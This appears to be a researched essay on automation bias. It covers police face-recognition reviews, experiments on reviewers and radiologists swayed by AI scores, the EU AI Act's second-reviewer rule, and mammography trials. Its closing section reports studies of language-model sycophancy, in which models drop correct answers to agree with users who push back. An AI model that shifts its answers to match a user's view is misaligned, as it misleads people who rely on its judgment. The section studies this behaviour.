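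Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that called face-recognition results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination". The policy did not specify what such a determination involved, so an officer could believe that a lineup was enough. A lineup would not have been enough under Detroit's rule. But that rule applies only after a search, so it would not stop a detective from searching with an actor's photograph.

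### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Osorio accuses the detective, Ryan Kilmer, of relying solely on a face match, although the police department's policy allowed such matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

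The case is at an early stage, and Meredith has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Meredith was deciding whether to dismiss the case, and at that point a judge generally takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. He refused, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Other courts may find his reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

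A police department could still argue that a lineup corroborates a match, and courts would have to decide whether evidence that depends on the search counts as corroboration. Perhaps more usefully, Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant is also a reviewer, and a judge who reads only "93% match" has even less information than an officer with the candidate list.

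### Controls on the photograph

Police can also add controls before a bad photograph leads to a suspect. The simplest is to keep the original and log every edit. The Georgetown Center on Privacy and Technology recommended that departments document their edits and keep every version they submit to a search. The log should include searches that returned nothing useful, because they show that an operator kept trying.

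A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet directs departments to keep records of all facial recognition examinations and update them as the work proceeds. A department could reasonably read this as covering every edited version, but a rule that listed the original, the edits and the failed searches would be clearer. The ACLU alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida had no written requirement to document which images it submitted or how many candidates the system returned.

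The reviewer should also see the original. Garvie recommends comparing the candidate only with the original, without even a colour correction. That seems too strict, because brightening a dark photograph can reveal real detail. A reviewer could compare the candidate with the original first, record a conclusion, and then look at the edited version alongside the log. If the match is convincing only in the edited version, the reviewer can check whether the difference comes from better lighting or from a feature added from another person's face, such as a chin. This takes a few extra minutes and is probably the most useful of these controls for the effort involved, but nobody appears to have tested it.

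Some photographs are too poor for any of this to help. OSAC, the federal body that develops forensic standards, advises that face-recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and that the lower figure is enough only in ideal conditions. A working group founded by the FBI has published standards for processing images before a search. Such standards bind a police department only if a law or the department's own policy adopts them. Pinellas County, which runs the system that many Florida agencies use, warns about poor images in its training materials but, according to the ACLU, sets no numeric threshold.

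Garvie wants police to discard photographs that fall below a minimum standard rather than rebuild them. Police would lose some correct leads this way, which is serious in a murder case. But a photograph that needs a new mouth and chin provides little evidence, and an invented face can lead detectives to the wrong person.

The most demanding control is to have a second operator prepare a probe from the original without seeing the first operator's version or candidate list. A candidate who appears on both lists is less likely to be there because of one person's editing. This control would almost certainly have exposed the Harrelson search, since a second detective would be unlikely to think of the same actor. It would be less effective against an ordinary lookalike, who could appear on both lists because both operators started with the same blurred face. If both operators use the same 3D software,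 it may also add the same invented features to both probes.

No agency seems to require this. According to Garvie, some departments did require two analysts to agree independently on a candidate, but that protects against a bad edit only if at least one of them works from the original photograph. Having the same operator also search with the original would take less work. If a candidate appears only after the edits, the reviewer should at least know that.

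Records of these steps are of little use to a defendant who never sees them. Garvie found that defence lawyers typically received no information about edited photographs or celebrity lookalikes, or about how face recognition had led police to their clients. Her centre reported in 2016 that prosecutors in Pinellas County had given the public defender's office no face-recognition information in the 15 years the system had been running.

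## Reviewers who see a face-recognition result

The reviewer of a face search usually sees a similarity score beside each candidate, which is evidence about whether the faces match, and sometimes the candidate's criminal record, which is irrelevant to the comparison. Only a few experiments have tested how reviewers use this information. Most of them use one-to-one matching, a simpler task than a search, in which a system compares two photographs, as at a passport gate, and reports whether they show the same person.

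### Random scores and random biographies

Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 online participants in the United States two mock searches. Each search had a surveillance picture from a real investigation and three candidates whom a face-recognition program had supposedly returned. The researchers had actually found the candidates, all presumably innocent, through reverse image searches. Participants rated how much each candidate looked like the culprit, from 1 to 7, and then picked one or answered "none of them".

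In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each candidate a short biography. One biography described a man with convictions for similar crimes, one a man who had been in prison when the crime took place, and one a man who had served in the Coast Guard.

| Information beside the face | Average likeness (1–7) | Share of misidentifications |
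|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A high score made a face look more like the culprit's but did not change whom people picked. The 110 people who picked someone in that search split almost evenly among the faces with the three scores. The biographies had a weaker effect on how much a face looked like the culprit's, and it fell just short of statistical significance overall, but 43 of the 84 picks were of the man with a criminal record.

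This doesn't show that a criminal record biases reviewers more than a score does, because the two searches also used faces of different races. All the faces in the score search were White and all those in the biography search were Black, while 69% of the participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and bias affects hard judgments most, so race could explain the difference. The candidate with the score of 98 also always came first on the page, so part of the effect on likeness may come from position. The experiment with reordered fingerprint lists has the same problem.

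Many participants were also inattentive. Twenty-two picked the man who had been in prison at the time, perhaps because they noticed the prison sentence but missed the dates. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when the researchers asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

A more basic limit is that neither search included the culprit, so every pick was wrong and following a random score could not help a participant. The experiment shows that a number can change how a face looks to people, but not whether reviewers would do better without the number, because real scores carry information. The use of laypeople is less of a limit because many working users also lack training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

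### What a label changes

An older experiment helps explain how a system's answer affects a reviewer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, analysed the answers of 343 people who each judged 12 pairs of faces on paper. Two of the three groups saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another person. The labels were right only half the time. The third group saw no labels.

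People accepted 25% of the pairs that showed different people when the label was "same person", 17% when it was "different people", and 19% when there was no label. The labels shifted answers about true matches in the same direction. People accepted 72% of these pairs with the "same person" label, 66% with the "different people" label, and 70% with no label.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of true matches that people accept and F the share of false ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

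d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means people distinguish matches from non-matches better, and a higher c means they demand more likeness before they accept a match. The label made no clear difference to d′, which was 1.24 for pairs marked "same" and 1.38 for pairs marked "different", with overlapping margins of error. But c was 0.05 for "same" and 0.27 for "different", so people accepted less likeness when the label was "same". Looking harder at the faces would therefore not correct the bias. Thompson modelled the same kind of threshold shift for forensic examiners.

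Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person made no difference, although more participants distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). More recently, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* tested whether people follow a supposed expert. Its 195 participants watched short clips in the style of security footage and then decided whether a face belonged to the person in the clip. Before some decisions, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional skill at recognising faces, had declared a match. This made them more accurate and more confident when the face did belong to the person in the clip. Participants with better face memory were no less influenced, but only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

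### Better than unaided, worse than the system

Howard and colleagues used labels that were no better than chance. If the labels had been right 95% of the time and had shifted people's judgments by the same amount, accuracy would have risen only from about 75% to 77%. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found a larger gain with a system that was usually right. In their first of five experiments, 53 people judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the system's answers on screen. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 97.6% of the time. Accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a control group without help stayed at 75%.

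The system got 82 of the 84 pairs right, so anyone who had accepted every answer would have scored 97.6%. With the system's help, the average participant got about 70 right. That participant must have overruled at least 12 of the system's correct answers, or about 14 if they caught both of its errors.

The real system behind the simulation had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers introduced the errors themselves, using the pairs that were most borderline for it. In their last experiment, they put some errors on the pairs that people found easiest, which over 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still often missed these errors. When the system was right only 55% of the time, using it neither raised nor lowered people's accuracy, even if nobody had told them how poor it was. People seem to have some sense of a system's overall quality but little ability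 to tell when a particular answer is wrong.

Newer experiments are consistent with these 2022 results. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used the actual errors of FaceNet, a 2015 model that was right on about 93% of their face pairs. In three experiments with 247 participants in total, the average participant never did better than the system alone. When the system's answer was wrong, people's accuracy was about 19% lower in the first experiment and 29% lower in the third.

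Some of that drop may be due to harder faces, since people and systems tend to struggle with some of the same pairs. The system's answer was wrong for only 14 of the 192 pairs in the first experiment, so a few very hard pairs could have a large effect on the result. Carragher and Hancock reduced this problem by comparing the same pairs with and without the system's answer.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 30 of the 94 participants beat the system without any help, and 40 did when they had its answers but no information about its accuracy. The photographs were easy, taken minutes apart in good conditions, so fewer people might beat a modern system on them. But a police force could test its reviewers to find out which of them would lose most by not seeing the score.

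The form of the result seems to affect confidence more than accuracy. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller and colleagues (2024) gave people either a similarity score or a yes or no. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the yes or no were more willing to accept a match and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Kokje and colleagues showed people a similarity percentage together with the yes or no. This raised accuracy by about one percentage point and made people more certain, but it did not help them spot the wrong answers. If reviewers see a result at all, a score without a yes or no may be safer.

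### Judging before seeing the result

In all of these one-to-one tests, people saw the system's answer before or while they made their own. Under sequential unmasking, which some forensic laboratories use, the reviewer would record a judgment first. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, compared the two procedures. In one group, 74 people judged 80 pairs of faces. They answered each pair without help, then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 95% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The other group was 74 people from an earlier study who had seen the system's answer from the start.

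The two groups were similarly accurate. When the system was wrong, those who had judged first gave the right final answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the others. This difference is the opposite of the thesis's prediction, but it is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The two groups also came from separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

The thesis's figures imply that, on trials where the system was wrong, people were right about 78% of the time before they saw its answer. They then changed a right answer to a wrong one on 14% of these trials and a wrong answer to a right one on 0.3%, which lowered their accuracy to 64.5%. In a second experiment, with 56 students, confidence gave students little protection against the system's errors. Even when they had answered "definitely", they moved towards a wrong answer from the system 43% of the time,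 by changing their own answer or becoming less sure of it.

Later research is slightly more favourable to judging first. Kokje and colleagues summarise early evidence from three papers on face matching, one of which (Hua and Carragher, 2024) appears to study the same procedure as the thesis. They report that overall accuracy hardly changes when people judge first or see the system's answer only on request, but that people's reliance on the system and their confidence do change. They also cite two studies of other kinds of decision in which people who judged first were less likely to follow wrong advice.

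People who have already answered will still change their answer on bad advice, especially when the faces are hard to match. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) had 320 people answer before any suggestion appeared. Those with machine support could then revise their answers. On the harder pairs, inaccurate suggestions misled people more, and people were also worse at telling whether the system was accurate. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

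The main advantage of judging before seeing the score is therefore that it leaves a record of any change of mind. When reviewers see the score from the start, nobody can tell whether it affected their judgment.

### What hiding the score costs

A reviewer who never sees the score can't copy the system's errors, but one who is worse than the system at matching faces will reject many of its correct matches. Carragher and Hancock's first experiment roughly measured both effects. When the system correctly reported a match, people's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points more than in the control group. When it wrongly reported one, their accuracy fell by about 12 points more than in the control group, although that figure comes from only two pairs.

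Suppose the two effects are equal. Let p be the chance that a match reported by the system is right, V the value of confirming a true match, and C the harm of confirming a false one. Showing the result then does more good than harm if

p × V > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently C / V < p / (1 − p).

In the experiment, 41 of the 42 matches that the system reported were right. Showing the result was therefore worthwhile unless a false match does more than 41 times as much harm as a missed match. At a passport gate, where almost all travellers carry their own passports, a reported match is very likely to be right. In a police search, the offender may not be in the database, and then every candidate is wrong. If a reported match is right only half the time, showing the result is worthwhile only if a false match does no more harm than a missed match. It is hard to accept that it does no more harm, because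 some people have spent months in jail after a false match.

Hiding the score and treating the reviewer's answer as final also has a drawback, because reviewers often make mistakes. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2015 study in which people compared a face with eight candidates from a commercial system. Participants picked the right person in only 45% of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected 45% of the lists that did not. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work also made errors on more than half of the lists.

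For face searches, as for fingerprint lists, Stewart and Kukucka describe a choice between hiding the scores permanently and revealing them once the reviewer has recorded a decision. Revealing them after the decision seems better here too. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest following good practice for eyewitnesses by showing candidates one at a time and reminding reviewers that the culprit may not be among them.

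A police force could also have a third party combine the two judgments so that neither affects the other, as Howard and colleagues suggest. The reviewer would rate the likeness without seeing the score, and the third party would calculate a weighted average of the rating and the score. In earlier research that Carragher and Hancock cite, such averages were more accurate than people or systems alone. Those results come from independent judgments, so they don't apply to a reviewer who has already seen the score. The gain from averaging is a good reason to record the reviewer's judgment before showing the score, even though the experiments found little or no gain in the reviewer's own final accuracy.

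### Article 14 and the second reviewer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both over-reliance and second reviewers. Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may do little to reduce that bias. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people were influenced by a system's answers even when told to ignore them.

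Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates, and most of the experiments tested this kind of check. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so police searches, where a false match can lead to an arrest, could be exempt.

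These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to remote biometric identification.

The Act does not define "separately". It could mean only that each person checks the faces and confirms the match individually, even if the second knows what the first decided. The Act's preamble fits this weaker reading, since it allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic log entries could be enough to record the separate checks. The purpose of the rule favours a stricter reading, because a second confirmation adds little if it merely repeats the first. But the text does not clearly require the second person to work blind, and it does not require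 the system's score to be hidden from either person.

At the error rates in Howard and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer who sees the label "same person" would confirm 25 of 100 false matches reported by the system. If a second reviewer always agrees with the first, both confirm all 25. If the second also sees the label but doesn't know the first reviewer's answer, both confirm about 6. If the label is also hidden from both reviewers, they both confirm about 4. The last two figures assume independent errors, so they are too low for real cases. Even so, hiding the reviewers' answers from each other seems to prevent far more errors than hiding the system's answer from both.

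A police force could adopt the stricter reading without waiting for a court to rule. The software would have to hide the first reviewer's answer until the second had recorded theirs. If the log also listed what each reviewer had seen before answering, an inspector could check whether the two judgments were independent.

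## Reading medical images before or after the AI

Most of the face-matching experiments tested volunteers with nothing at stake. Medical research includes experiments on specialists and a large randomised trial that counted the cancers radiologists found and missed. The results seem to conflict. Specialists in the experiments often adopted an AI system's mistakes when they saw its answer, but radiologists in the trial who saw the AI's output found more cancers than those who worked without it.

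### Four reading workflows

A hospital can combine radiologists and an AI system in four main ways:

| Workflow | What the radiologist sees before judging | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | The image and the AI's output | Nothing |
| AI after a first reading | The image only | The AI's output, until the radiologist records a judgment |
| AI as an independent second reader | The image only | Each reader's answer from the other, until someone combines them |
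| AI sorting images | The image, and often the AI's risk score | Low-risk images from a second radiologist, or from all radiologists |

Sorting determines who reads an image, but it can also influence how they interpret it. A radiologist who knows that an image came from the low-risk pile knows that the AI rated it low-risk, even if the software hides the score. Hospitals can also combine these workflows, as the Swedish trial did.

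### The pathology experiment

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few cancer cells. The experts first made their estimates without the AI, then assessed the same images two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

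The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They planted no errors, but the AI made many. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of 25%, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side, again matching the AI.

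By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can be true because an expert who moves from 10% to 27% when the real figure is 24% gets closer to the truth but crosses to the wrong side of the line.

Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, which happened 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 in 280 without. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, that difference could well be due to chance.

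To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted the experts' second estimates to a weighted combination of their first estimates and the AI's:

second estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate (plus a constant).

The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. These weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because no comparison group made both estimates without the AI. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers, as the retested fingerprint examiners did. If the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both tend towards the truth, they will be similar even when the expert ignores the AI. Some of the 38 harmful changes might also have happened without the AI.

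### Does judging first help?

The pathologists saw the AI's estimate from the start of the second round. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had already compared that workflow with judging first. In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's output immediately. The other made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise the diagnosis.

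| | AI from the start | AI after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 8 |
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only for findings on which radiologists usually agree.

Participants who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output followed it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. After seeing the output, they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so they might have done better by following it more.

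The overall accuracy figures are not very informative. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93% and beaten both groups. With 19 participants, the small differences in accuracy could also be due to chance.

A newer experiment found much less resistance to AI advice among people who had judged first. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms (breast X-rays) alone, then with AI advice, then with advice and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. They secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first,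 and revised a correct answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after an initial reading.

The figure for radiologists who saw the advice first may include some who would have chosen the wrong category anyway, whereas the other figure counts only changes of mind. So judging first may have helped even less than the small gap suggests. It is hard to say why these radiologists followed the advice so often when the veterinary radiologists hardly changed their judgments. Perhaps a shift of one category is easier to accept than a new finding.

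Both rates fell to about 17% with heatmaps, but that round came last, when the radiologists knew the images and the software better. The planted errors may also have made heatmaps look too useful. If the researchers changed the recommendation but not the heatmap, the mismatch could have revealed the error. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap is more likely to match its recommendation.

Pesapane nevertheless recommends judging the image before seeing the AI's output. His opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. The final answers in his own experiment give this advice little support.

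Judging first may also take longer. A 2026 meta-analysis of lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, estimated that AI marks added about 78 seconds per case when shown after a first reading and saved about 11 seconds when shown from the start. Neither change was statistically significant, and the veterinary radiologists who judged first took no longer than the others.

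### Wrong marks and missing marks

The best-known figures on the effect of bad advice come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
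|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they do not show how much accuracy the radiologists lost by seeing wrong advice. Measuring that loss would require knowing their accuracy on the same images without advice. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column, which would make the drops larger. A radiologist can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer.

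*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader caught 71% of them alone but only 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 alone.

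A missing mark seems to have reassured the readers. Surprisingly, they did better with the AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. One explanation is that the marks came with scores, and a low score can also be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal case that six of the ten readers flagged without the AI. Only two flagged it after seeing the AI's marks, which had scores of 10% and 35%.

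Another possibility is that readers had become less willing to call anything suspicious by the second round, which would lower detection and false alarms together. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody read the images twice without AI. False marks misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers. Of the brain scans that the AI wrongly marked, these readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

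### Keeping the two readings separate

*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) used 26 radiologists' readings of 150 mammograms to compare showing radiologists the AI's marks with keeping the radiologist's and the AI's readings independent. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reading catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears.

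| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| One radiologist who sees the AI's output | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two independent radiologists | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist and the AI, independently | 91.8% | 83.0% |

The independent pairs caught more cancers partly because the researchers counted a case as positive if either reader flagged it. This rule also includes false alarms from either reader. If the same rates held among 10,000 women, 60 of whom had cancer, keeping the AI separate would catch about four more cancers than showing its output, but would cause almost 900 more false alarms.

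Screening programmes avoid most of these false alarms by having radiologists discuss disputed cases, but the radiologists can see the AI's answer during the discussion. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, the AI read each mammogram independently alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a trade news site, reports that discussion led to a recall (calling the woman back for more tests) in 4.6% of cases flagged by the AI alone and 14.2% of cases flagged by one radiologist alone. This gap alone does not prove bias, because many of the AI's flags may have been false alarms. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers worried that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it was wrong and too seldom when it was right. Even so, replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI led to about 4% more detected cancers.

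Showing radiologists a first reading but hiding whether a person or an AI made it may lead them to correct fewer of its errors. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the marks of a first reader, randomly either a person or an AI. The radiologists corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew which it was and 13.6% when they did not. They were also more likely to overturn a wrong AI reading than a wrong human one. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI was the first reader (80.8%) than when a person was (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

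### What the Swedish radiologists saw

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to its 2023 safety report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, which radiologists could see from the start. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each of those scored 10, about a tenth of the total.

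For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the image first without these marks and then with them, but the procedure did not include recording a judgment in between, as sequential unmasking would. They were also instructed to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In both groups, when two radiologists read a mammogram, the second could see the first one's assessment.

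Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial still met its main goal of showing that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers. Radiologists did about 44% fewer readings with AI.

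The rise in sensitivity does not translate directly into a benefit for patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, gives the number of cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%.

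Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed afterwards. Unless the AI group happened to include more women with cancer, most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening without AI. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, and others might never have caused harm.

The trial also can't show which reading order is best. The AI group differed from the comparison group in its scores, marks, number of readers and recall instructions, and nobody tested these differences separately. The comparison group wasn't blind either. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes how two radiologists read independently in Danish programmes, and the Swedish workflow might have a smaller advantage over independent reading.

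### How biased readers can still do better

Seeing the AI's output can make radiologists worse on some images and better on many more. Let f be the share of cancers that the AI flags, g the rise in detection among those, and l the fall in detection among the cancers it misses. Radiologists find more cancers overall if

f × g > (1 − f) × l.

Suppose the AI flags 80 of every 100 cancers, and that readers' detection of the other 20 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment. Readers would then miss about six more of those 20, but they would still detect more cancers overall if the flags raised detection of the flagged 80 by more than eight points. That seems achievable, since the AI's output raised overall sensitivity by 15 points in the study by Brancato and colleagues. The same shift of attention can reduce detection of unflagged cancers and increase detection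 of flagged ones. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported on another eye-tracking study in which AI improved accuracy and helped radiologists concentrate on suspicious areas.

The gains can also come from how a programme uses its staff. In the Swedish trial, only the mammograms that the AI scored as most likely to show cancer got a second reading. This can help even if every radiologist trusts the score too much, as long as the score is accurate.

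Laboratory studies and trials therefore answer different questions, and their percentages are not comparable:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct estimates that wrong advice overturned, out of all estimates with AI | 7% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Correct first readings revised towards wrong advice, out of cases with wrong advice | 34% |
| Taib and colleagues | Detection of cancers that the AI missed | Fell from 71% to 39% |
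| Gommers and colleagues | Detection of all known cancers | 80.5% with AI, 73.8% without |

The first two results differ less than they appear to. Pesapane and colleagues planted errors in 30% of cases, so the changes of mind they counted would amount to about 10% of all readings. If the AI were wrong in only 3% of cases, the same behaviour would spoil about 1% of readings. The real figure could be higher, because radiologists who rarely see the AI make mistakes may check it less carefully.

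Some patients can be harmed even when the average result is good. In the Swedish trial, if a woman's cancer received a low score, one radiologist read her images instead of two, and that radiologist had already seen the score. Hiding the score until the radiologist has recorded a first reading might catch some of these cancers while keeping the benefits of sorting by score. Another trial of this kind might not settle the matter, because interval cancers are so rare that even 106,000 women were too few to measure a modest difference. A cheaper study would record readings before and after the score appears, wait for the interval cancers, and count how many a radiologist had first flagged and then dismissed.

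## Language models that follow the user's view

Radiologists who see an AI system's output may adopt its mistakes. Users can also influence a language model's judgment by unintentionally revealing which answer they expect. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. Models are also subject to anchoring, so a number or an earlier answer in the conversation can shift their judgment even if nobody has endorsed it.

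### How an opinion gets into the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it. That text combines the evidence, the wording of the question, the user's remarks and the model's own earlier answers. A case manager can send a fingerprint examiner the print and hold back the confession, but a user who types "I'm fairly sure the same person signed both of these, can you confirm?" sends an opinion along with the evidence. A leading question such as "Which features show that these signatures match?" implies an opinion without stating it.

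Training on human approval helps explain why models tend to follow such opinions. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. If some raters choose an answer because it agrees with them, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. The problem is worst on questions that raters can't check, where agreement may be the clearest difference between the two answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in many commercial assistants and traced it partly to these preference judgments. This explanation is disputed, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) indicates.

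### How often models give up a correct answer

The usual test is to ask a question, object to the answer, and ask again. Results vary widely between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), an objection with no content changed 38.6% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but only 10.7% from Mistral 7B and 0.8% from Gemma 2 9B.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models. They replayed each conversation with a line of pushback from the user and again with that line deleted, and counted only the extra changes of answer that the line produced. Some lines stated the opposite view, while others merely questioned the answer. These are the results for four of the models on 240 short moral dilemmas, in percentage points:

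| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

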